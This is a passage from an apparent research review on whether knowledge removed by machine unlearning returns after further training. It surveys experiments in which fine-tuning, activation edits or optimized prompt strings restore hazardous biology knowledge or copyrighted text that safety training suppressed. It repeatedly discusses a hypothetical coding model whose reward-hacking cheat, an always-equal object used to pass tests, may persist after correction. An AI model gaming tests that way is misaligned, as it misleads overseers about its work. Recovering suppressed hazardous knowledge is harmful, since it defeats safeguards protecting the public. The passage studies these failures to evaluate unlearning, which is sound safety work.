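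Fazel and colleagues tested two existing unlearning methods on two public collections of facts, with three ways of scoring a fact. In every combination, the forgotten facts recovered more than they did in a retrained model given the same further training. In one case, the unlearned model ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as the retrained model did, but further training then restored about as much as the method had removed. Most of this recovery came from the rows for entities, and little came from the rows for relations.

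They predict the effect of further training with the tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step on one fact changes the score of another. If Δθ is the change that further training makes to the parameters, then approximately

Δθ = −Φᵀ(K + σI)⁻¹r.

Here r lists how much the edit worsened the score of each fact in the new training data, relative to the original model. K is the tangent kernel for those facts, I is the identity matrix, and Φ records how each fact's score depends on each parameter. σ is smaller when training is longer. The formula takes the damage in r, adjusts it for overlap between the facts so that training does not correct the same damage twice, and converts the result into a change in the parameters. If the edit damaged none of the facts in the new data, r is zero and further training does not change the edit.

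The formula also gives the fraction of an edit that survives further training. If λ measures how strongly a direction in the parameters affects the scores of the new training facts, the surviving fraction in that direction is σ/(λ + σ), so directions that strongly affect those scores lose most of the edit. The fraction in the worked example, 1/(1 + mk²), has the same form, with λ = mk² and σ = 1. In that example, each relearned item's own part of the weights absorbs some of the correction, which leaves some of the common push in place, much as a shorter training run would.

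If this account is correct, an edit should last longer when it avoids the directions that later training repairs. Fazel and colleagues built an unlearning method on that principle. It predicts the repair while computing the edit, and adjusts the edit so that the facts will stay forgotten. Compared with the better of the two existing methods, it reduced the extra recovery by 46–63% on one collection and by 50–82% on the other. When they switched off only the prediction step, recovery more than doubled. This supports the mechanism more strongly than the recovery alone does, because changing the supposed cause changed the effect.

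The prediction is approximate because the formula assumes that scores change linearly and that training is simpler than it was in the experiments. Some of the forgotten facts came back even with the new method. The formula is also much easier to apply to these models than to language models. A fact in a knowledge-graph embedding uses only three rows, so it is possible to list the other facts that depend on them. Nobody has a similar list for the weights that produce "tides permitting". The theory predicts that the comment will return if the honest solutions mainly weakened something common to all cheating and the hardcoding examples strengthen it again. It gives no reason to expect the comment if the two cheats depend on separate weights, or if the correction also changed the weights that store the comment itself.

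## Do withheld facts return after retraining on some of the forgotten ones?

In the small networks of the 1980s, retraining on some random digit pairs brought back others. Deeb and Roger looked for the same effect in a language model. They made it unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on most of them, and tested it on the rest. The retrained facts are the partial signal, and the withheld facts are the untaught details.

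### How the test estimates what remains

Deeb and Roger define removal as leaving nothing in the weights that reveals which answer the model had learned. Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so they estimate it from accuracy. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and apply unlearning to both. Then they fine-tune the model on T and test it on V, a procedure they call retraining on T. If unlearning only made the model less inclined to give such answers, training on T should reverse that for V as well. If unlearning removed the answers in V, training on T cannot supply them.

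High accuracy on V therefore shows that the weights still held the answers. Low accuracy is weaker evidence of removal, because some other method might have recovered them. Deeb and Roger make this explicit by defining the best unlearning method as

U* = argmin over U of max over attacks of E[accuracy on V],

where each attack may use the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and E is the average over ways of splitting the facts. The maximum covers every possible attack, and retraining on T is only one of them.

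### The facts and the unlearning methods

The experiments used four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- **Years** asks when major events of the 20th century took place, such as the release of Pac-Man in 1980.
- **MMLU** is a standard exam covering many subjects. Deeb and Roger sorted it into ten categories with little information in common, then used four for T, one for V and five to check that the model kept its other knowledge.
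- **WMDP-Deduped** covers hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. The original collection contained near-duplicates, so training on one question could teach the answer to another. Strict filtering reduced 3,260 questions to 785.
- **Random Birthdays** pairs invented names with random birth years, such as Aidan Li with 1965.

The model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had learned the first three kinds of fact in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a huge collection of text. It could not have learned the birthdays that way, so Deeb and Roger taught it those by fine-tuning. Each experiment used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, and a second run withheld a different 157.

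The researchers compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forgotten facts while still doing well on other text. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes text about the forgotten subject and preserves that activity elsewhere. Random incorrect answer trains the model on false versions of each fact. All three methods used ordinary sentences, whereas retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so success did not depend on repeating one format. For the main comparison, the researchers limited the strength of unlearning so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%.

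The main measure is

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining.

The original model needs the same retraining because practice with the question format can improve its score too. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the original Llama model scored 63.2% on Years without retraining, and 68.3% after unlearning with gradient difference and then retraining. Dividing the second score by the first would give a recovery rate of 108%.

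The recovery rate does not subtract lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If the original model scores 70%, the recovery rate would be about 36% even if the facts had been completely removed.

### Facts from pretraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three sets of facts from pretraining and all three unlearning methods. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to Years so strongly that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the withheld dates. They also tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After they tried many learning rates, the treated model did as well on the withheld questions as the original model did after fine-tuning.

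*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on Years with a later Llama model. RMU lowered its accuracy from 68.4% to 33.0%, and retraining on T raised accuracy on the withheld facts to 64.3%.

They then looked for the cause inside the model. Its internal activity on the forgotten facts varied mostly along a few directions, which many of the facts shared. Unlearning mainly changed the activity along those directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. Their approximate formula for the fraction reversed along direction k is

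1 − exp(−c σ_k² T_r),

where σ_k² is the variance of the activity along that direction, T_r is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. This resembles the worked example above, in which relearning a few items removed a push common to all of them.

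### Methods after which little returns

Xiao and colleagues used this result to design a method that leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning objective, so unlearning mainly changes directions that differ from fact to fact. They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of each training update. With both added to RMU, accuracy on Years was 31.7% after unlearning and only 33.7% after retraining. With both added to a different base method, accuracy was 25.9% after unlearning and 30.9% after retraining, and the model's score on a general exam fell only from 65.1% to 63.8%.

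These results do not show that the facts were removed. The formula explains why retraining would take longer to reverse the new changes, and this could happen even if the facts were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger had already warned that their test could fail if the hidden facts were each stored in a separate place.

Longer retraining helps avoid mistaking slow recovery for removal. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) used 100 passes through the retraining data, compared with six in the original experiments, and still reported much less recovery than with older methods. But its held-out test sets were small, with about 29 biology questions and 41 cybersecurity questions (20% of 144 and 203).

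*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses open questions, which are much harder to answer by guessing. The 100 questions cover five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The paper's method, JensUn, trains a model to reply "No idea" to these questions while keeping its original output on others. It measures the distance from the desired output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit, so long training does less damage to the model's other abilities.

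Singh and colleagues counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer to any of several rewordings of the question, including versions that began with other questions and their answers. The original model knew 76 of the 100 answers. After unlearning with JensUn, it knew none. They then retrained an unlearned model on all the questions about two events and tested it on the 60 about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. At the original model's overall rate, it would have answered about 46 of the 60 correctly.

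In a second experiment, the model was retrained on part of a single topic, the Salem trials. Before retraining, it answered none of the 20 questions correctly. After retraining on 2 of them, it answered 0 of the other 18 correctly. After retraining on 5, it answered 1 of the other 15, and after retraining on 10, it answered 1 of the other 10.

The model answered only 9 of the 60 questions correctly, but that is too many to put down to guessing and suggests that some of the answers had survived. Singh and colleagues recorded only whether each answer was correct, so we don't know how the model responded to the other 51 questions. A wrong answer would suggest that the model tried and failed to recall the fact, while another "No idea" would mean that retraining had not undone the refusal, so the fact could still be there. Multiple-choice tests largely avoid this problem because the model has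 to choose an answer.

The result also depends on how long the model is trained to unlearn. Singh and colleagues retrained models on 400 questions about related events. This raised the score to 23% after 200 steps of unlearning with JensUn, but only to 3% after 400 steps. The same retraining raised the score to 53% after gradient difference, a weaker unlearning method, so just over half of the answers were recoverable.

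### Birthdays learned in fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger got a different result with the birthdays. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and random incorrect answer.

Deeb and Roger first reported that retraining recovered the birthdays after unlearning, but some names in that version of the dataset appeared more than once with different birth years. A reviewer for the conference ICLR asked about duplicate names, which led them to discover the mistake. They replaced the duplicates with unique names, reran the experiments, and could no longer recover most of the birthdays after two of the three unlearning methods. In their note on the correction, they do not explain why a few duplicates had such a large effect.

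They also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, which is a necessary control for this test. Its best accuracy on the withheld birthdays was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. This control is worthwhile even when the facts look unrelated. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), training on questions about some invented people significantly improved accuracy on questions about others.

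If the original model scores close to 100% on the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below about 35%. This is at most a few points above the control model's accuracy, so there is little or no excess recovery.

The test might still have missed birthdays that remained in the weights. To find out whether it could detect them, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to retain them:

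1. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly.
2. They froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, so the weights that had learned the birthdays did not change.
3. During unlearning, they also trained the model to keep answering questions about other random birthdays, so it had to learn whose birthdays to hide.

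The model then scored 35% on the birthdays it was meant to hide and 82% on the others. After retraining on T, it scored 83% on the withheld birthdays, about 52 points more than the control model. The test can therefore recover random birthdays that remain in the weights, even when the model has learned to hide some and not others. This makes it more plausible that removal explains the low recovery in the main experiment. But all the hiding took place in one half of the network, and Deeb and Roger caution that natural cases may differ.

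Guo and colleagues later ran the birthday test on two models while developing their own unlearning method, KUnBR. The method takes blocks of layers that seem to hold many of the forgotten facts, puts them back into the original model, and trains them there to unlearn those facts while the other layers stay frozen. Before unlearning, Llama 3 gave the correct answer for 99.3% of the birthdays and Zephyr, a smaller model, for 96.1%.

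| Unlearning method | Llama 3 after unlearning | Llama 3 after retraining | Zephyr after unlearning | Zephyr after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23.5% | 87.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Gradient difference | 64.9% | 80.2% | 32.5% | 46.5% |
| RMU | 36.3% | 88.5% | 46.5% | 54.1% |
| Random incorrect answer | 61.7% | 73.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% |
| KUnBR | 36.9% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 47.1% |

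The Llama results appear to contradict the corrected finding. Part of the conflict arises because two of the methods, gradient difference and random incorrect answer, barely worked. They left the model with more than 60% accuracy before any retraining, so most of what it knew afterwards had never disappeared. Gradient ascent, which only trains the model to do worse on the forgotten facts, is harder to reconcile with that finding. It reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, and retraining then restored almost all of it.

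Guo and colleagues do not say whether they used the corrected birthdays. If they used the version with duplicate names, the high recovery would match what Deeb and Roger found before the correction. The Zephyr results are well above 31.2% but far below what the model originally knew. These results neither confirm nor overturn the corrected result.

Guo and colleagues measure recovery as the difference between the scores before and after retraining, which ignores how much a method removed in the first place. With KUnBR, Llama's score rose 7 points, from 36.9% to 43.9%. With another method in their comparison, it also rose 7 points, from 71.3% to 78.3%. By this measure the two methods are equally good, although the second left most of the birthdays in place.

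### What the gap could mean for behavior learned late

Deeb and Roger suspect the birthdays were different because fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which further training can easily reverse. If so, corrective training might remove a recently learned cheat more thoroughly than unlearning removes facts from pretraining. This matters for reward hacking, which developers often discover late in training.

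*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) offers some support. It compared real faces and landmarks that models learned in pretraining with invented ones they learned in fine-tuning. The models lost the invented ones much faster during unlearning. But fast forgetting does not rule out a later return, and the two sets differed in content as well as in when the models learned them.

The type of content may itself affect how easily a model unlearns it. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) used fine-tuning to teach one model random strings, personal information and false statements, then applied unlearning. The model unlearned the random strings faster than the rest, even though it had learned everything at the same stage. The test was whether an observer could tell that a text had been in the training data. For the random strings, this became difficult after two passes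 of unlearning but easy again after further passes, so the difficulty after two passes did not mean lasting removal.

Randomness alone does not prevent a fact from being recovered. Hinton and Plaut's digit pairs were random and came back, as did the birthdays in the model built to hide them. The exact years of historical events are also hard to infer from one another, yet they returned about as fully as the other facts from pretraining. Still, a random birthday might be easier to erase without a trace because it has no connection to anything else the model learned.

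The stage at which the model learned the facts doesn't fully explain whether they return, and the unlearning method evidently matters too. The birthdays returned after RMU even though the model had learned them in fine-tuning. Few of the Years facts, which came from pretraining, returned after the newer methods.

Random Birthdays was the only set of fine-tuned facts that Deeb and Roger tested, and it differed from the others in several ways. The people were invented, the years were random, and the model learned the facts after pretraining. A better comparison would mix random birthdays into the pretraining text of one model and fine-tune another on real events it did not know. If late learning keeps facts from returning, the birthdays should return and the real events should not. If random content keeps them from returning, the opposite should happen.

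The comment "tides permitting" is like a random birthday because it is arbitrary and the invented coding model first learned to write it late in training. The always-equal object is more like a fact from pretraining, because the model had probably seen it in ordinary code. Reward training may only have taught the model to use it against tests. Corrective training could then erase the comment but leave the model's knowledge of the exploit intact, whichever explanation of the birthday result is right.

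## Do details return when the new training data has nothing to do with them?

Deeb and Roger's relearning data always contained part of the forgotten material. Other researchers have left all of it out, and in several of their experiments the details still came back. Their relearning data ranged from biology papers to novels to Latin filler text, and some of it is more closely related to the forgotten material than it sounds.

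### Ten passages of general biology

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the Zephyr model on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. It answered 64.4% correctly before unlearning and 29.9% after RMU, not far above guessing. They trained a second version with negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable form of gradient ascent. They trained a third with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of safety training, to prefer a refusal to the correct answer.

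They then fine-tuned each version on a few examples, some from the forgotten subject and others from general biology papers. WMDP's creators had filtered those papers by keyword to exclude the topics of the benchmark's questions.

| Corrective method | Accuracy before relearning | After 5 examples on the forgotten subject | After 10 examples of general biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
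| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Training the RMU version on ten general biology examples restored 92% of its lost accuracy, so that it answered about 400 more questions correctly. Those ten examples can hardly have supplied the answers, since each was at most 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Training on 1,000 such examples restored all three versions completely.

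Łucki and colleagues also recovered the answers without any training. They compared the internal activity of the original and unlearned models on the forgotten subject, took the average difference at each layer, and removed that direction from the activity as the unlearned model ran. This raised accuracy after RMU to 64.7%. The weights never changed, which addresses some critics' concern that relearning teaches a model the knowledge the test is meant to detect. The original model helped locate the direction, but accuracy still reached 52.5% when the researchers estimated it from the unlearned model alone, using Wikipedia text for contrast.

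Łucki and colleagues call the general biology papers unrelated information, but the papers are unrelated only to the answers and belong to the same science as the questions. That shared subject matters when other researchers try data less related to the questions.

### Forgotten photographs

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch, which gave them the ideal control that experiments on language models usually lack. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Then they made it unlearn 500 atypical photographs from the 5,000 of airplanes and trained it further on only the other 49,500 images.

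After unlearning, the network classified about 50% of the forgotten photographs correctly. After further training that included none of them, it classified nearly 100% correctly. A retrained model stayed at 50%, so the excess recovery is almost 50 percentage points.

The retrained model scored 50% because learning from ordinary airplanes let it recognize some unusual ones. When Siddiqui and colleagues chose typical photographs instead, the unlearned and retrained models behaved alike. A network that has seen thousands of ordinary airplanes needs to memorize only the atypical photographs. It will label another ordinary airplane correctly whether or not it has seen that photograph before, so the label doesn't count as an untaught detail.

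Many of the unlearning methods also failed when the forgotten images came from all ten classes, where a preference for one answer would not help much. This makes it less likely that the network had simply become readier to answer "airplane" when every forgotten photograph showed an airplane.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the forgotten labels returned more fully when an unlearning method left the weights closer to their original values. This fits the older idea that relearning moves the weights back towards a previous solution. Harvey and Stone had observed this even when the new training pairs were unfamiliar. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods that push the weights far from their original values, and these resisted relearning much better.

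### Exact wording from novels

A sentence from a novel is a much larger detail than a label, and a model couldn't work out its exact words from a plot summary. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, would reproduce such sentences after fine-tuning on a different author's books. All three had received safety training and refused direct requests for long extracts from copyrighted books.

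The researchers cut novels by Haruki Murakami into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize the plot of each. They fine-tuned the models to turn each summary back into the excerpt. Then they gave the models summaries of excerpts from 51 books by other authors and collected 100 attempts at each.

Their measure, book memorization coverage, is the fraction of a book's words that the model reproduces in at least one attempt. They calculate it in four steps:

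1. In each attempt, find every run of five or more consecutive words that also occurs somewhere in the book.
2. Cut out any wording that the summary already contained, and keep what is left of a run only if it is still at least five words long.
3. Mark the matching words in the book.
4. Divide the number of marked words by the number of words in the book.

Suppose a story is 1,000 words long. One attempt reproduces words 101 to 112, and another reproduces words 108 to 130. Together they mark 30 words, so the coverage is 3%.

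The three fine-tuned models averaged 48.5% coverage of the 51 books. GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7.4% on the study's full set of 81 books and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. The averages cover different models and books, so their ratio is only a rough guide to the effect of fine-tuning.

The 48.5% coverage is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it combines 100 attempts at every excerpt. In addition, 77% of the covered words lie in runs of five to nine words, some of which any fluent writer might produce. Only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of the average book, lie in runs of 50 words or more. These long runs are much stronger evidence, because a model that had never been trained on the book would have practically no chance of producing one. Their share varies widely between books, and in the most extreme case they covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.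 The longest run in the study exceeded 460 words.

Liu and colleagues could not test a copy of GPT-4o that had never read these books, so they varied the fine-tuning data instead. They randomly chose five pairs of authors, trained on one author in each pair and tested on the other. The results were much the same as with Murakami, so the effect did not depend on his novels. They then compared two other kinds of fine-tuning data on a single test book, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories produced only a slight rise in coverage and almost no long runs.

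The machine-written stories are the most useful control, because training on them taught the same task in the same format. Learning to expand a summary was evidently not enough to make a model recite *The Handmaid's Tale*. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which almost certainly included Woolf but not the machine-written stories. This makes sense, because a model that has memorized Woolf can do well in fine-tuning by reciting her, and may learn to recite other books too. When it trains on new stories, it has no memorized text to recite. But Woolf's prose also differs from simple machine-written prose in many other ways. Novels by human authors published after the model's pretraining ended would make a better control.

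Another comparison comes closer to the full sequence of learning, correction and relearning. Llama 3.1, an openly available model, has a base version, which has only been pretrained, and an instruction-tuned version, which has also been trained to act as an assistant. The base version reproduced a large amount of text from the test books, and the instruction-tuned version hardly any. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned version on Murakami brought most of the text back. The fine-tuned model also reproduced much of two French novels, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

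For the invented coding model, the hardcoding examples would serve the same role as Murakami's novels. The novels experiment shows that a generic signal of this kind can bring back very specific details. But there is reason to expect less detail to return after a developer's own correction. Liu and colleagues reversed the general training that makes a model a safe assistant, whereas a company that finds "tides permitting" in its code would train against that cheat directly.

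### Shared topic or shared sentence structure

If the relearning data does not have to contain the forgotten material, something else about it must decide how well it works. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who compiled the *BLUR* tests, concluded that the topic matters most. They scored each model by how much of the original model's answer it gave, counting the longest sequence of words that appeared in both answers in the same order and dividing by the length of the original answer. These are the scores after gradient ascent:

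| Forgotten subject | Before relearning | After closely related text | After loosely related text | After lorem ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The first two rows support their conclusion. The third supports it only weakly, because the loosely related text, about popular car brands, restored nearly as much about famous people as text about films and celebrities did, and slightly more after NPO. Training on lorem ipsum lowered the scores for famous people after all three unlearning methods that Hu, Kale and colleagues tried, although they write that relearning improved every score.

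The scores may also reflect recovered fluency. Gradient ascent had left the model answering the WMDP questions in near-gibberish. Training on any normal English could make its sentences more coherent, and coherent sentences share more words with the original answers even when their facts are wrong.

Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison, training on each kind of text for the same number of steps and recording the best score reached during training. The advantage of closely related text largely disappeared. For Harry Potter, even lorem ipsum did about as well as the other texts.

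They then designed an experiment to separate topic from sentence structure. It uses TOFU, which contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers took a model that had learned all of them, made it unlearn ten of the authors, and then tested whether it could still give those authors' full names. One question, for example, asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. There were two sets of relearning data:

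- **Same topic:** other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- **Same structure:** questions asking for the full names of authors the model had not unlearned, such as one born in Taipei.

To check that the second set really was closer in form, they counted the fewest single-character changes, d, that would turn one sentence into another. Their similarity score is

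similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence).

The same-structure questions averaged 0.45 in similarity to the test questions, and the same-topic questions averaged 0.23.

The same-structure questions restored more of the forgotten names than the same-topic questions did after all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the same-structure questions brought names back within a few steps of relearning, while the same-topic questions brought back none, however long relearning lasted. This is surprising because only the same-topic questions contain the names. By the definition used here, the names are therefore untaught details only in the same-structure condition.

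The worked example of a common push helps explain this. The test questions all had the same form, so unlearning could suppress the answers by changing how the model responds to questions of that form. Training on other such questions would then reverse the change for all of them. Yoon and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. In the unlearned model, a training step on same-structure questions changed the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on the forgotten questions themselves.

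Their experiment does not fully isolate sentence structure, however, because the same-structure questions also ask for the same kind of fact. A model that had learned to withhold full names might start giving them again after any practice at giving names, whatever the wording. Yoon and colleagues partly address this. When they rephrased the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, relearning brought back less. Rephrasing changes the wording but not the kind of fact requested, so wording does seem to matter, though the more varied training may also have weakened the model's knowledge of the names.

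### When Wikipedia restores nothing

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on Wikipedia extracts did not bring back forgotten knowledge, which seems to contradict Łucki and colleagues. The researchers studied methods related to RMU that alter a model's internal activity on the forgotten subject. Some push the activity in a random direction. Others push it in a direction associated with a trait such as truthfulness, or remove the part of the activity along that direction. The researchers then applied the fine-tuning procedure of Łucki and colleagues, using between 5 and 1,000 examples. Text from the forgotten subjects brought the knowledge back, and so did general text from the same fields.

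Part of the disagreement is about words. Łucki and colleagues called a collection of general biology papers unrelated, while Dang and colleagues call the same collection relevant. Both groups found that fine-tuning on these papers restored the forgotten answers. Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned on Wikipedia, but the figures they quote for unrelated information come from the biology papers.

Details can also return when the new training data is about a different subject. Dang and colleagues made their models unlearn biology and cybersecurity together. In the version that pushed the model in a random direction, accuracy on the biology questions was 26.8% after unlearning. Training on five examples of cybersecurity text raised it to 58.1%, close to the original model's 63.9%. Those examples contained no biology, but the model had unlearned both subjects through the same push, so reversing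 it for one could reverse it for the other. The transfer was much weaker in the versions that pushed towards truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal, where the same five examples raised biology accuracy to 34.3% at most.

Wikipedia also differed because Dang and colleagues used it as their retained data during unlearning, training the model to keep its internal activity on that text unchanged. Under the formula that Fazel and colleagues derived for knowledge graphs, further training on that text should leave the edit in place, because there is no damage to repair. The general biology papers were not protected this way, so unlearning could easily have disturbed the model's activity on them.

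The same thing could happen with the coding model. Suppose the company mixed honest chemistry answers into its corrective training to keep the model good at chemistry. A tester who later used chemistry questions as relearning data might see no sign of the always-equal object even if the weights still held the whole trick.

But protection during unlearning does not always prevent recovery. Several of the methods that Siddiqui and colleagues tested also trained on the retained images during unlearning, and further training on those images still restored the forgotten labels. The NPO and DPO models of Łucki and colleagues were also trained on general biology questions during corrective training, yet later training on ten such questions restored much of what they had lost. The protection may have been incomplete in these cases, leaving some damage for later training to repair. The amount of relearning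 also differed widely. Siddiqui and colleagues used at least ten passes through 49,500 images, compared with three passes through at most 1,000 Wikipedia extracts.

Researchers could test this explanation by applying the same unlearning method to two copies of a model, protecting Wikipedia text in one and general biology text in the other. They would then retrain each copy on each kind of text separately. If protection explains the failure, each copy should recover the forgotten answers only when retrained on the kind of text that was not protected in it. If the subject matters more, both copies should recover the answers only when retrained on biology.

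## Can details appear although nothing persisted?

Suppose the corrected coding model trains on the hardcoding examples and then starts to use the always-equal object. The old training may be the reason, but the model could also have worked out the trick from the examples or known it since pretraining. A model that had lost the old cheat could do the same. Each of these possibilities makes the detail more likely to appear when nothing persisted, which lowers the likelihood ratio. A control model can reveal most of them, because it can infer, guess or absorb a detail in the same ways.

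### When the test teaches the answer

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Zhili Feng and colleagues tested whether relearning can improve a model's answers about people it never learned about. They used Phi-1.5, a small language model that is older than TOFU and so could not have learned about its invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each author, and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on questions withheld from fine-tuning rose significantly. In a model that had learned about the authors and then unlearned them, the same rise would have looked like the return of suppressed knowledge.

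Feng and colleagues blame accidental patterns in the questions. One possible source is that the same authors appear in both the training and the withheld questions. The paper treats each question as if it were about a different author, but there are ten questions per author. If the researchers divided the questions at random, more than 90% of the withheld questions would be about an author who also appears in the 500 training questions. Knowing where an author was born helps with a question about the author's nationality. The wrong options could also reveal the answer. If they are usually shorter than the correct one, a model can learn to pick the longest option without knowing anything about the author.

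Yoon and colleagues got the opposite result with the same invented authors. They took a model retrained without the ten forgotten authors, gave it the same relearning data as their unlearned models, and asked for the authors' full names. It scored 0% at every check up to 47 training steps, whether the data shared the topic or the sentence structure of the test questions.

The question format probably explains much of the difference. When a question has four options, a model that knows only that an author comes from Kuwait can pick the right name if the other three sound Norwegian. Yoon and colleagues counted an answer only if it contained the exact full name, so a model could score zero and still have learned something. Their same-topic data stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but the retrained model still could not name him when asked for the author born there on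 a certain date.

Feng and colleagues also found that format mattered within individual models that had unlearned hazardous biology. After retraining, these models chose the correct letter about as often as the original model did. But when they were scored by the probabilities of the written answers, accuracy did not recover in the same way, particularly after NPO. Format is therefore a plausible explanation for the conflicting results on the invented authors, though neither paper tests it directly, and the two experiments also used different models and relearning questions. A direct test would be to retrain one model on a single set of relearning data and score it in both formats, with all the questions about any one author kept together in either the relearning data or the test set.

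For the same reason, a tester should let the coding model write its own comments. If the tester asked it which of four comments fitted the program, a faint clue in the hardcoding examples could be enough to determine its answer.

Prompts can cause a similar problem. Łucki and colleagues had searched for a string of 100 tokens that would make an unlearned model answer biology questions when placed in front of them, and reached an accuracy of nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compared the information in those answers with the capacity of the string. A choice among four options takes 2 bits, so for about 1,300 questions the answers amount to

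1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the string can hold up to

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The string therefore has room for the answers, but the calculation does not show that it contains them. The search used fewer than ten questions, which could hardly have supplied the answers to all the other questions.

To test whether a prompt can add knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the answers and used that model, with seven of the questions, to search for a new string. They then put the string before the questions given to the ordinary version of the model, and its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that prompts can inject knowledge, but the string might simply have helped a small model answer multiple-choice questions. A string found with the ordinary model, which had not seen the answers,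 would have been a useful comparison.

Calculating information capacity is even less help with relearning data. Picking out one two-word comment from a million takes 20 bits, and a few dozen programs can hold far more than that. To find out whether the tested model learned the comment from those programs, the tester has to train a control model on them.

### Details that follow from other facts

Some facts come back because others imply them. A knowledge-graph embedding that has forgotten Marie Curie's birthplace may still encode that she went to school in Warsaw and that her parents taught there. Further training on those facts makes Warsaw a likely birthplace again. Fazel and colleagues found that even models retrained without the forgotten facts regained some of them in this way. In the unlearned models, the same training also undid part of the edit, so the rise in their scores does not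 show how much came from inference and how much from undoing the edit.

Arithmetic is a simpler case. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that teaches a small model the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. The software then teaches the model one fixed wrong answer to each sum, and finally retrains it on the correct answers to 57 of them. The model is tested on the other 24. The manual reports no results, but even a perfect score would not show that the model had kept 24 separate answers, because it could calculate them if it had gone back to adding.

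The wrong answers would make better untaught details because no rule connects them, so a model could not work out some of them from the others. A tester could train the model until it stopped giving the wrong answers, retrain it on 57 of them, and look for the other 24.

The toolkit uses a similar idea when it teaches rules. For the rule "add 18 to the sum", it trains a second model on answers that add a random amount between 1 and 18. Nobody can infer the withheld answers from this training data, so the second model's score on those answers measures what chance and memory produce. Marques and colleagues compare the score of the model trained on the rule with this baseline rather than with zero.

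Inference is harder to notice when the clues are spread across many examples. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), language models combined clues from separate training documents. One model could identify an unnamed city as Paris, and others, trained only on the results of individual coin tosses, could determine whether the coin was biased. A single toss reveals almost nothing about bias, so checking the training data one example at a time would not have revealed it.

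The same could happen with the hardcoding examples. Suppose the tester deletes every comment, but all the programs come from a project that schedules ships, and none of them mentions tides. A model trained on all of them might still start joking about tides, which would make the exact words "tides permitting" less surprising than they looked. The sister model would show this, because it would start joking about tides too.

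### Details from pretraining

A model can also have known a detail before it learned the bad behavior. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned a Llama model on 400 pairs of terms and codes from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological terms in which mitochondrion is GO:0005739. They withheld another 400 pairs, of which the model already knew 21. It gave the correct code for about 22 of the other 379 (5.8%) at some point during 20 passes of training.

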